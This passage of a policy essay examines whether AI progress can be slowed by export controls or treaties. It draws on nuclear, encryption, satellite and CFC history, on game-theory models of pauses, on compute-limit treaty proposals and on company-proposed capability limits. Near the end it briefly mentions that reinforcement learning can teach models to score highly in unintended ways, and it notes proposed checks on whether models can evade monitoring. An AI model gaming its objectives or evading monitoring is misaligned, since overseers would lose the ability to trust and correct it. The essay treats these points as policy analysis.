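*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies a similar model to AI. It assumes that the follower is six months behind and would take 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, which implies that about 81 per cent of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is less than six because compute keeps growing during the halt. The six and 12 months come from a scenario, so the model shows how much dependence on the leader matters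 but does not measure how dependent followers are.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons spread slowly, although every government knew after August 1945 that they worked.

| Country | First test | Years since the previous country's first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 3 |
| France | February 1960 | 7 |
| China | October 1964 | 5 |
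| India | May 1974 | 10 |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | 24 |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 8 |

Israel probably had a nuclear bomb by 1967, and South Africa built six before dismantling them around 1990, but neither country has acknowledged a test. Pakistan could probably have tested a bomb a decade before it did.

The Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb quickly partly because it closely copied an American design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had given the design to Soviet intelligence. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two.

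Countries that later sought nuclear weapons had less trouble designing a bomb than making the material for it. Between 1964 and 1967, a few young physicists with no weapons experience, working for an American weapons laboratory, designed a credible bomb from published information. But making enriched uranium or plutonium takes large plants and people who know how to run them. In the 1970s the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which could probably build a bomb about ten years later. Libya bought centrifuge equipment from Khan's network but had got little of it working when it gave up its weapons program in 2003.

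The political scientist Jacques Hymans found in 2012 that all seven countries that launched dedicated nuclear weapons programmes before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Hymans blames bad management by governments that interfered with their scientists. Many programmes also stopped for political reasons. South Korea and Taiwan gave up under pressure from the United States, on which they relied for defence, and Sweden decided that a bomb would take too much money from its other forces. War and inspections ended Iraq's programme. These obstacles delayed the spread of the bomb by decades, but they arose only after it had been invented.

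### Encryption and satellites

Encryption software needs no rare materials, and American export rules could not contain it. For much of the 1990s, companies could generally export it only with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days using about 120 computers. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, did it in three and a half hours. Philip Zimmermann's email encryption program PGP was not limited to 40-bit keys, and it spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. The rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters later exported its code in books and scanned it in Europe.

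Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in June 1999, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption. The US government dropped most of its restrictions on exporting encryption in January 2000. When the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and two colleagues counted again in 2016, 63 per cent of the 865 products they found came from outside the United States.

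These shares count products rather than sales. Most people abroad used American browsers, which often came with weak encryption, so the rules probably delayed everyday use of strong encryption by several years. But they did little to stop anyone determined to get it.

When the United States tightened its export rules for satellites, customers turned to suppliers in other countries. American manufacturers had helped investigate the crash of a Chinese rocket in 1996, and critics in Congress said this had improved China's missiles. From March 1999 Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as weapons, so foreign buyers had to wait for licences even for parts. The engineer Ryan Zelnio calculated in 2006 that the American share of the market had fallen from an average of 83 per cent before the change to 50 per cent. The French company Alcatel, which began selling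 satellites without restricted American parts, increased its share from about 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004.

The rules cannot explain all of this, because demand also collapsed after the telecoms boom and European manufacturers were already improving. But foreign customers could still get satellites, and China launched one of the French ones in 2007. The French line was designed to avoid American parts, but Alcatel's successor dropped it in 2013 after it turned out to contain a few that an American supplier had misclassified. Congress allowed looser rules that year, except for sales to China.

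### How far behind Chinese and open-weight models are

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so people often use the lag between open-weight and closed models to estimate the lag between Chinese and American ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the time from when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a fixed set of tests to the open-weight model's release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, and by 3 December 2026 it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out.

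Other tests give longer lags. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared hacking ability using an Epoch AI index. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK AI Security Institute had earlier found a gap of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which promotes open models, found a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete.

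The measured lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train on its questions. Release dates also understate the American lead, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. To account for this, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch AI's average lag of seven months for Chinese models. A lag of six to nine months therefore seems more realistic than three.

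### Chip export controls

The United States tries to preserve that lag by restricting China's access to compute. It limits sales of advanced AI chips, orders for such chips from foreign factories, and exports of chipmaking machines. Chinese companies or their suppliers found a gap in each restriction, and officials took months or years to close it. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim describes several of the early gaps.

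| Date | Change in the rules | How companies responded |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on chips that are both fast at computing and fast at exchanging data, and on chipmaking machines | Nvidia sold China versions that exchanged data more slowly |
| October 2023 | Limits on those versions too | Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, and smuggling continued |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory | Chinese companies had already stockpiled it |
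| January 2025 | Stricter checks on who orders chips from foreign factories | Huawei had already obtained about three million chip dies from TSMC in Taiwan through another company |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case approval for sales of Nvidia's H200 | China blocked most imports to help its own chipmakers |
| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that rent many chips to Chinese companies | Existing providers must get permission by 17 February 2027 |

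The controls have left China with much less compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) used satellite images to follow the construction of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, the first AI building opened in June 2025, and by August 2026 the site had chips equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s.

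That is only 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Horinger is limited by its chips rather than its power supply. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per unit of electricity as the chips in Chinese data centres, so a Chinese site with the same power supply as an American one would have about 40 per cent of its compute.

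China would be further behind if the controls had worked as intended. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would have been about a third of China's compute. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites more recent figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which put smuggled chips at about a fifth of China's compute and rented foreign compute at nearly a quarter.

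The November rule targets rented compute, covering foreign data centres that give Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that each 10% of rented compute the rule stops will put China's largest training clusters a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. The effect depends on enforcement, because the rule exempts compute used only for recommending content, such as short videos, and a developer could try to claim that exemption for AI training.

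US curbs on overseas computing are already affecting Chinese companies. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's next model, due in November, may slip to early 2027 or later. Moonshot's major releases, now six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all its foreign compute. But China's total supply of compute will probably keep growing. ServerNews reports that before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected it to rise from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s to 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad. Without any rented chips, China would still have the equivalent of 6 million, more than it has now.

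### Domestic chips and efficient methods

China's own chips cannot fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory, however, should grow from nearly three times to nine over the same period. Together, the 2028 figures imply that the chips Huawei could make with domestic memory would provide about 1 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11 per cent.

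The bank UBS forecasts that domestic companies will supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. But their share could be that high because foreign chips are missing from the market, even if buyers get far fewer chips than they want.

Others besides Bornstein and Bedi have linked the controls to DeepSeek's efficient methods. Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that limited compute and capital had contributed to Chinese companies' focus on efficiency. DeepSeek did develop an important way to reduce the memory a model needs while it writes, but it is unclear whether scarcity makes developers better at finding such methods overall. American companies spend far more on compute, so they also have strong reasons to save it, and they can test more ideas. ChinaTalk therefore doubts that Chinese developers innovate faster.

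Efficient methods also help the leading developers once someone publishes them, as DeepSeek did with its own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a method narrows the gap only if it helps developers with little compute more than those with a lot. If both gain equally, the controls may have slightly sped up progress at the frontier without bringing China closer to it.

Chip controls leave the leading companies free to continue, so they do not directly delay frontier AI. But if the United States slowed down, the controls would reduce how much of the lost research China could replace. Anthropic claims that closing the remaining gaps could lock in a US lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese rivals, and its estimate assumes that the government can stop both smuggling and copying.

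### Copying a model's outputs

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is a cheap way for a follower to catch up. The original developer has to discover how to solve a problem through expensive trial and error, whereas the follower can start from worked solutions. In one experiment, training a small DeepSeek model on 800,000 examples from a stronger one raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that developers also use distillation legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models.

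The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The Institute for Progress estimated, from limited evidence such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, that distillation lets the Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months. ChinaTalk thinks followers also save time in other ways, such as buying specialised training data more cheaply a few months after the leaders did. It estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones.

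These estimates are rough because nobody can observe how China's AI industry would perform without American models to learn from. But distillation is certainly common. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Its new defences have since reduced the amount collected by 90 to 99 per cent, but may cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. Anthropic expects the companies to find ways around these defences.

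A developer that relies on copying may also find it hard to take the lead. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought distillation could help a company catch up with the leader but rarely overtake it. The article draws a comparison with the Soviet Union, which ordered its engineers to copy American chips exactly and never caught up. ByteDance can afford to develop more of its own methods, but smaller Chinese companies need frequent releases to raise money.

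### What spreads slowly and what spreads quickly

Chip-making spreads most slowly. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and depend on a few suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the smallest circuits. The Dutch company ASML, the only seller of those machines, took about two decades to develop them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype. It produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so. Hiring experienced people evidently saves years, but it does not provide the rest of the supply chain.

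Large data centres spread somewhat faster, since a country with enough chips can build one in two or three years. Practical skill spreads only as fast as the people who have it move. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese companies pay much less and offer less compute for experiments. If the United States restricted its own research, more of these people might leave, and China would gain their skill while American research slowed.

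Published methods spread within months, and released weights spread within hours, since even the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte. Training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but anyone who has the weights can run it on a few of them, and no government can recall copies of released weights.

Better algorithms weaken even chip controls over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years at the low end of that range, or fewer than 30 in two years at the high end. A limit on chips can therefore keep a rival behind the newest models for much longer than it can keep the rival from matching today's capabilities.

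Molecular assemblers would probably spread differently. The first would require rare equipment and skills, so other countries might need many years to build their own. But if an assembler could copy itself, as Drexler proposed, a country that obtained one working machine and its instructions could make more without the original equipment.

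## International treaties that restrict a technology

When one country restricts research, others can take over much of the work. A treaty makes this harder by restricting several countries at once. In the earlier ten-year example, one country's 40 per cent cut delayed the technology by only about five months. If countries with 90 per cent of the world's research agreed to the same cut, and outsiders could replace only a tenth of the loss, the technology would be delayed by about 26 months, or about seven if world effort doubled every year.

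A treaty can also ease governments' fear of falling behind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It also estimates that if both countries paused but let everyone else continue, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years.

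ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down without a treaty, because Chinese developers make so much of their progress by following American ones. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. But when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. If officials always want a larger lead, only evidence that China is also holding back is likely to reassure them.

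### Why rivals find it hard to hold back together

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the problem as a game in which two countries each choose whether to pause AI development or advance. The numbers are invented. Each country values survival at 1 and sole control of the most powerful AI at 4. The countries share control equally if they make the same choice, but a country that advances alone gets all of it. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. In each cell below, country A's payoff comes first.

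| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so they race. Trust would not help, because a country certain that its rival would pause would gain even more by advancing.

This differs from Grace's game, in which a player who trusts the other to wait should also wait. The difference comes from how dangerous it is to advance alone. If a lone developer faced a chance of catastrophe above 34 per cent, instead of 20 per cent, each of Gan's countries would also prefer to pause if the other did. So if both governments came to believe that AI was that dangerous, they would need much less policing.

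No world government exists to make countries keep their promises, so Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, argues that a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each country does better by joining and complying than by staying out or cheating. As Dugoua (2023) summarises in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett's models predict that countries sign only when cooperation is cheap, so a treaty requires little more than they would have done anyway. Negotiators can achieve more by punishing countries that stay out or by making compliance cheaper.

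### Germs, bombs and refrigerators

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors, but a government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union, which had helped draft the treaty, held a veto there.

The Soviet Union then expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments understood the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. Because the treaty had no verification, it did not ease the fear of falling behind. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head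 of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed that the Americans had given up their own weapons.

A ban on biological weapons is hard to verify because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and a small hidden sample can grow into a large stock. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose companies' trade secrets. Joy had hoped that new forms of intellectual property would protect those secrets.

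Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency account for their uranium and plutonium, which inspectors can measure. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, which gives them a reason to comply. The agency assumes that a bomb needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month.

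These inspections have failed too. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. Many countries have since agreed to let inspectors visit undeclared sites. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later, while India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

In 1963, John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is one reason, along with American alliances and badly managed weapons programs. A government that broke the treaty had to hide large plants for years, which gave others time to respond.

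The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. Members agreed to halve their production and use of CFCs by 1998. They also restricted trade in CFCs with non-members and threatened to ban imports of goods made with CFCs. This largely met Barrett's condition, because a country that refused to join risked losing its customers. Within a decade, production and use had fallen by more than 80 per cent, and members had replaced the planned cut with a complete ban.

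Dugoua measured how the Montreal Protocol affected research on substitutes for CFCs. She counted American patents and scientific papers that mentioned 14 possible substitutes, and compared them with those on other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but did not affect ozone. Using difference-in-differences, she estimated that the protocol increased patents on the substitutes by 400 per cent and papers by 500 per cent. Her estimates fell to about 135 and 180 per cent when she compared the substitutes with a weighted mix of other chemicals chosen to match their earlier trend. Some of the growth may have come from chemists who switched from the comparison chemicals, so research across chemistry as a whole probably grew less.

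Some writers think the protocol succeeded because substitutes already existed. Dialogue Earth notes that DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, identified a leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Dugoua replies that chemists had known about most of the substitutes for decades but still had to test whether they were toxic and adapt equipment to use them. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, patents should have jumped as soon as governments signed, but they rose gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. Both accounts are probably partly right. Promising substitutes made the first cut in CFCs acceptable to industry. That cut made the remaining research worth paying for, and the research made a complete ban affordable.

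A treaty can redirect research as well as restrain it. Economists have long argued that when something becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. This tendency helped the Montreal Protocol, because every invention that replaced CFCs made it easier to comply. A treaty that limited computing power would reward inventors who found ways to train AI with less of it, and their inventions would make the treaty easier to evade.

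### A treaty on training compute

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written the most detailed proposal for an AI treaty. The institute is a non-profit that expects superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at every mental task) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. The United States and China would lead the treaty through a joint council and press other countries to join. The halt in developing more capable AI might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems.

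The treaty would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Training DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, roughly four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as those in self-driving cars.

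To enforce the limit, governments would first have to find the world's AI chips. They would use sales records, electricity data, intelligence and surprise inspections, and would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors at these sites would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

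Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed, at the usual 16-bit precision, would need about two weeks to perform 10^22 operations and about four years to perform 10^24. So for now a small hidden cluster poses little threat. But if better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds a year, then in four years the same chips could take under three weeks to train a model as capable as one that would take them four years today. Some improvements also arrive suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

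Scher and colleagues want to ban research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify. They admit restricting research is usually a bad idea, but think that a limit on compute would fail within years without the ban. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers, and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field.

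Earlier treaties suggest that restricting research on algorithms is the weakest part of the plan. A large data centre resembles a uranium plant, since it is expensive, uses a lot of electricity and is visible from space. Research on algorithms is more like biology research, which is easier to hide. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff for well over a decade, and a government could hide a few hundred AI researchers more easily. Those researchers would struggle more to test their ideas without many chips, so controlling chips would slow them down even if inspectors never found them.

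### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, a co-author of the treaty proposal, later examined how governments could lose the ability to carry it out. Some of the obstacles he lists are political and could disappear, such as governments' refusal to accept inspections. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites under the START treaties although they deeply distrusted each other. The spread of chips into small or hidden facilities would be difficult to undo, and the discovery of better algorithms or the training of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo.

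A developer might also divide a large training run among many small clusters, each within the legal limit. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the number of chips they may contain, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such a run would create. These measures would make the treaty more intrusive, and a capable government might still disguise the traffic.

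A developer who deletes a dangerous model cannot prove to a rival government that no copy remains, because ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Once someone had trained such a model, inspectors would have to monitor the use of AI as well as its training, which would be difficult because a few chips are enough to run a model.

A treaty signed now would probably have to restrict the use of the best models for AI research. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a more dangerous one, and Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development by August 2026. When Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025, they could more safely assume that people could keep using every existing model. Companies would find a treaty that restricts existing models harder to accept.

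Barnett recommends steps that would preserve the option of restricting AI later without restricting it now. Governments could require new chips to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing instead of buying chips, and keep chipmaking machines out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. American chip controls already do some of this, but they are part of a rivalry with China that makes a joint inspection system harder to negotiate.

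### How long an agreement could last

Gan asks how long two countries would keep to a pause. As before, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped completely. Both countries stop improving their official models, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. A secret programme started later in the pause would therefore have more chips and catch up faster.

If one country cheats and the other finds out in time, the other restarts its own programme and both end up in the race, with a payoff of 1.0 each. A cheat who escapes detection gets 3.2, and a country that complies gets 2.5 before it pays for monitoring. Cheating is therefore unattractive if the chance of timely detection is at least 32 per cent. If monitoring would uncover a secret programme m times a month on average, the chance of detecting it within w months is

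1 − e^(−m × w).

As w shrinks, m has to grow, and Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27 × m. A country will pay at most 1.5, which is how much better off it is in a joint pause than in a race.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower would need to catch up secretly | Cost of enough monitoring | Would both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
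| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

In this example, cooperation lasts about 19 of the planned 36 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it would last almost 32 months, and if monitoring cost twice as much, the pause would never begin. A country that needed two months to restart its programme could rely on the agreement for only about 11 months. If the treaty also committed the follower to match the leader's safety research, the pause would be more valuable to both and last about 25 months.

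Rivals of equal strength would find it harder to cooperate, because a country that cheated would take the lead at once. If a 12-month lead were enough to dominate the other country, the agreement would last for about 12 months. If a six-month lead were enough, the countries could not agree at all.

These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, so they are weak evidence of how many months a real treaty would last. The model is more useful for showing why the pause breaks down. The pause has a time limit only because compute keeps growing, so a treaty that also froze each country's stock of chips would remove the limit, though at great cost to the chip industry. Gan also assumes that the only punishment for cheating is a return to the race. If trade sanctions like those of the Montreal Protocol lowered a detected cheat's payoff from 1.0 to zero, a 22 per cent chance of detection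 would be enough to deter cheating, and the benefits of cooperation would still outweigh its drawbacks after 24 months.

The level of monitoring that counts as adequate in the model would alarm many officials. With a 32 per cent chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times out of three. To catch a cheat nine times out of ten at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend more than three times what it gains from the agreement. The model also omits the harm to a country's security from letting a rival's inspectors into sensitive sites.

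Greater danger does not always make the agreement easier to enforce. When Gan puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 80 per cent, a country that catches its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race. The rival knows this, so it has no reason to fear detection. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, which makes the threat to restart it more believable, so the agreement can work only from about the sixth month to the tenth.

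### Limits proposed by AI companies

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, unlike those of the Montreal Protocol, which tightened as substitutes improved. Altman and Brockman argued that common rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. They said OpenAI had weakened its competitive position by pausing training of its most capable models in September.

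They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely options for the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recommended the measure in an essay on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers could still reliably monitor their models' behaviour.

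In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea of shared measures and published the company's own figures, but objected that perplexity captures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems and write code, which can make it far more capable without improving its perplexity. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of four OpenAI models. A lower loss means a model predicts text better, and a higher score means it does better on tests of ability.

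| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Kaplan also warned that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to get high scores in unintended ways. Like the Montreal Protocol, a treaty based on this measure would redirect research, but possibly towards more dangerous methods.

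Developers could also cheat on the perplexity measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a company could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, checks on whether those models can evade monitoring, outside auditors based at the companies, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor.

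Altman and Brockman did not say where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Their plan therefore lacks the features that made the Montreal Protocol self-enforcing. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may also need government permission to avoid breaking antitrust law.

Neither government seems ready to supply what the companies' plan lacks. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Trump likewise promised in Shenzhen that nobody would stifle AI. China is friendlier to international institutions, and its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. But China has mostly presented such cooperation as a way to share AI's benefits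 with poorer countries, and advisers such as Gao Wen continue to put development first. Exchanging information about data centres or accidents would commit either government to much less than a halt would, and Scher and colleagues suggest starting with such steps.

### Concentrated power and lost benefits

A system that tracks chips and interviews researchers could help a government control its citizens. Scher and colleagues accept this but consider the alternative worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its builders might give unrivalled power to as few as one to ten people. They would limit the inspectors' authority and put it under the control of several countries. Their argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is near and its makers could control it. Even then, a council that began with two members would make decisions for everyone else, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty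 shows how long countries can resent rules that favour a few powerful members.

The treaty would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI. They could keep using existing models, which would reduce the loss, but a halt could last for decades. By the earlier calculation, if AI would eventually halve the death rate, each year of delay would lead to about 30 million additional deaths. A 20-year halt would then have to lower the chance of extinction by about 7 percentage points to be worthwhile, counting only people alive today. Scher and colleagues cite experts who put the risk at around 10 per cent, so by this standard the halt would have to remove most of it. People who think the risk is higher have a much stronger case for such a long halt.

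### What inspectors could check in nanotechnology

A treaty on atomically precise manufacturing would have no scarce input to track, such as plutonium for nuclear weapons or chips for AI. Assemblers would be made of common elements such as carbon. Researchers would probably develop them with scanning probes, vacuum chambers and ordinary computers, which thousands of laboratories already use for other work. A rule requiring inspections of all these laboratories would cover much of physics and chemistry, although hardly any of the laboratories are trying to build an assembler.

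The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a better model than the treaty on biological weapons. Its inspectors visit civilian chemical plants, where owners may cover equipment and papers that would reveal trade secrets. A nanotechnology treaty could require laboratories to declare any machine that builds objects by positioning reactive molecules, and let inspectors compare the machine with its declared design. Very few laboratories would have anything to declare today, so inspections would be cheap.

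Such a treaty could also adopt Kurzweil's narrower aim and ban only machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. Inspectors could check whether a machine depended on parts or chemicals that do not occur in nature, since a machine that did could not spread if it escaped. Governments might accept this ban easily now because nobody makes money from such machines. But they would have to write the definitions before anyone knew how to build a working assembler, and a definition based on scanning probes might not cover an assembler made from proteins.

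The best time to detect a secret programme would be before it succeeded, while it still needed skilled staff and specialised equipment and could build only tiny quantities. If it produced a self-copying assembler, one hidden machine could soon become billions. As with biological weapons, destroying the machines that inspectors found would then do little to prove that none remained.
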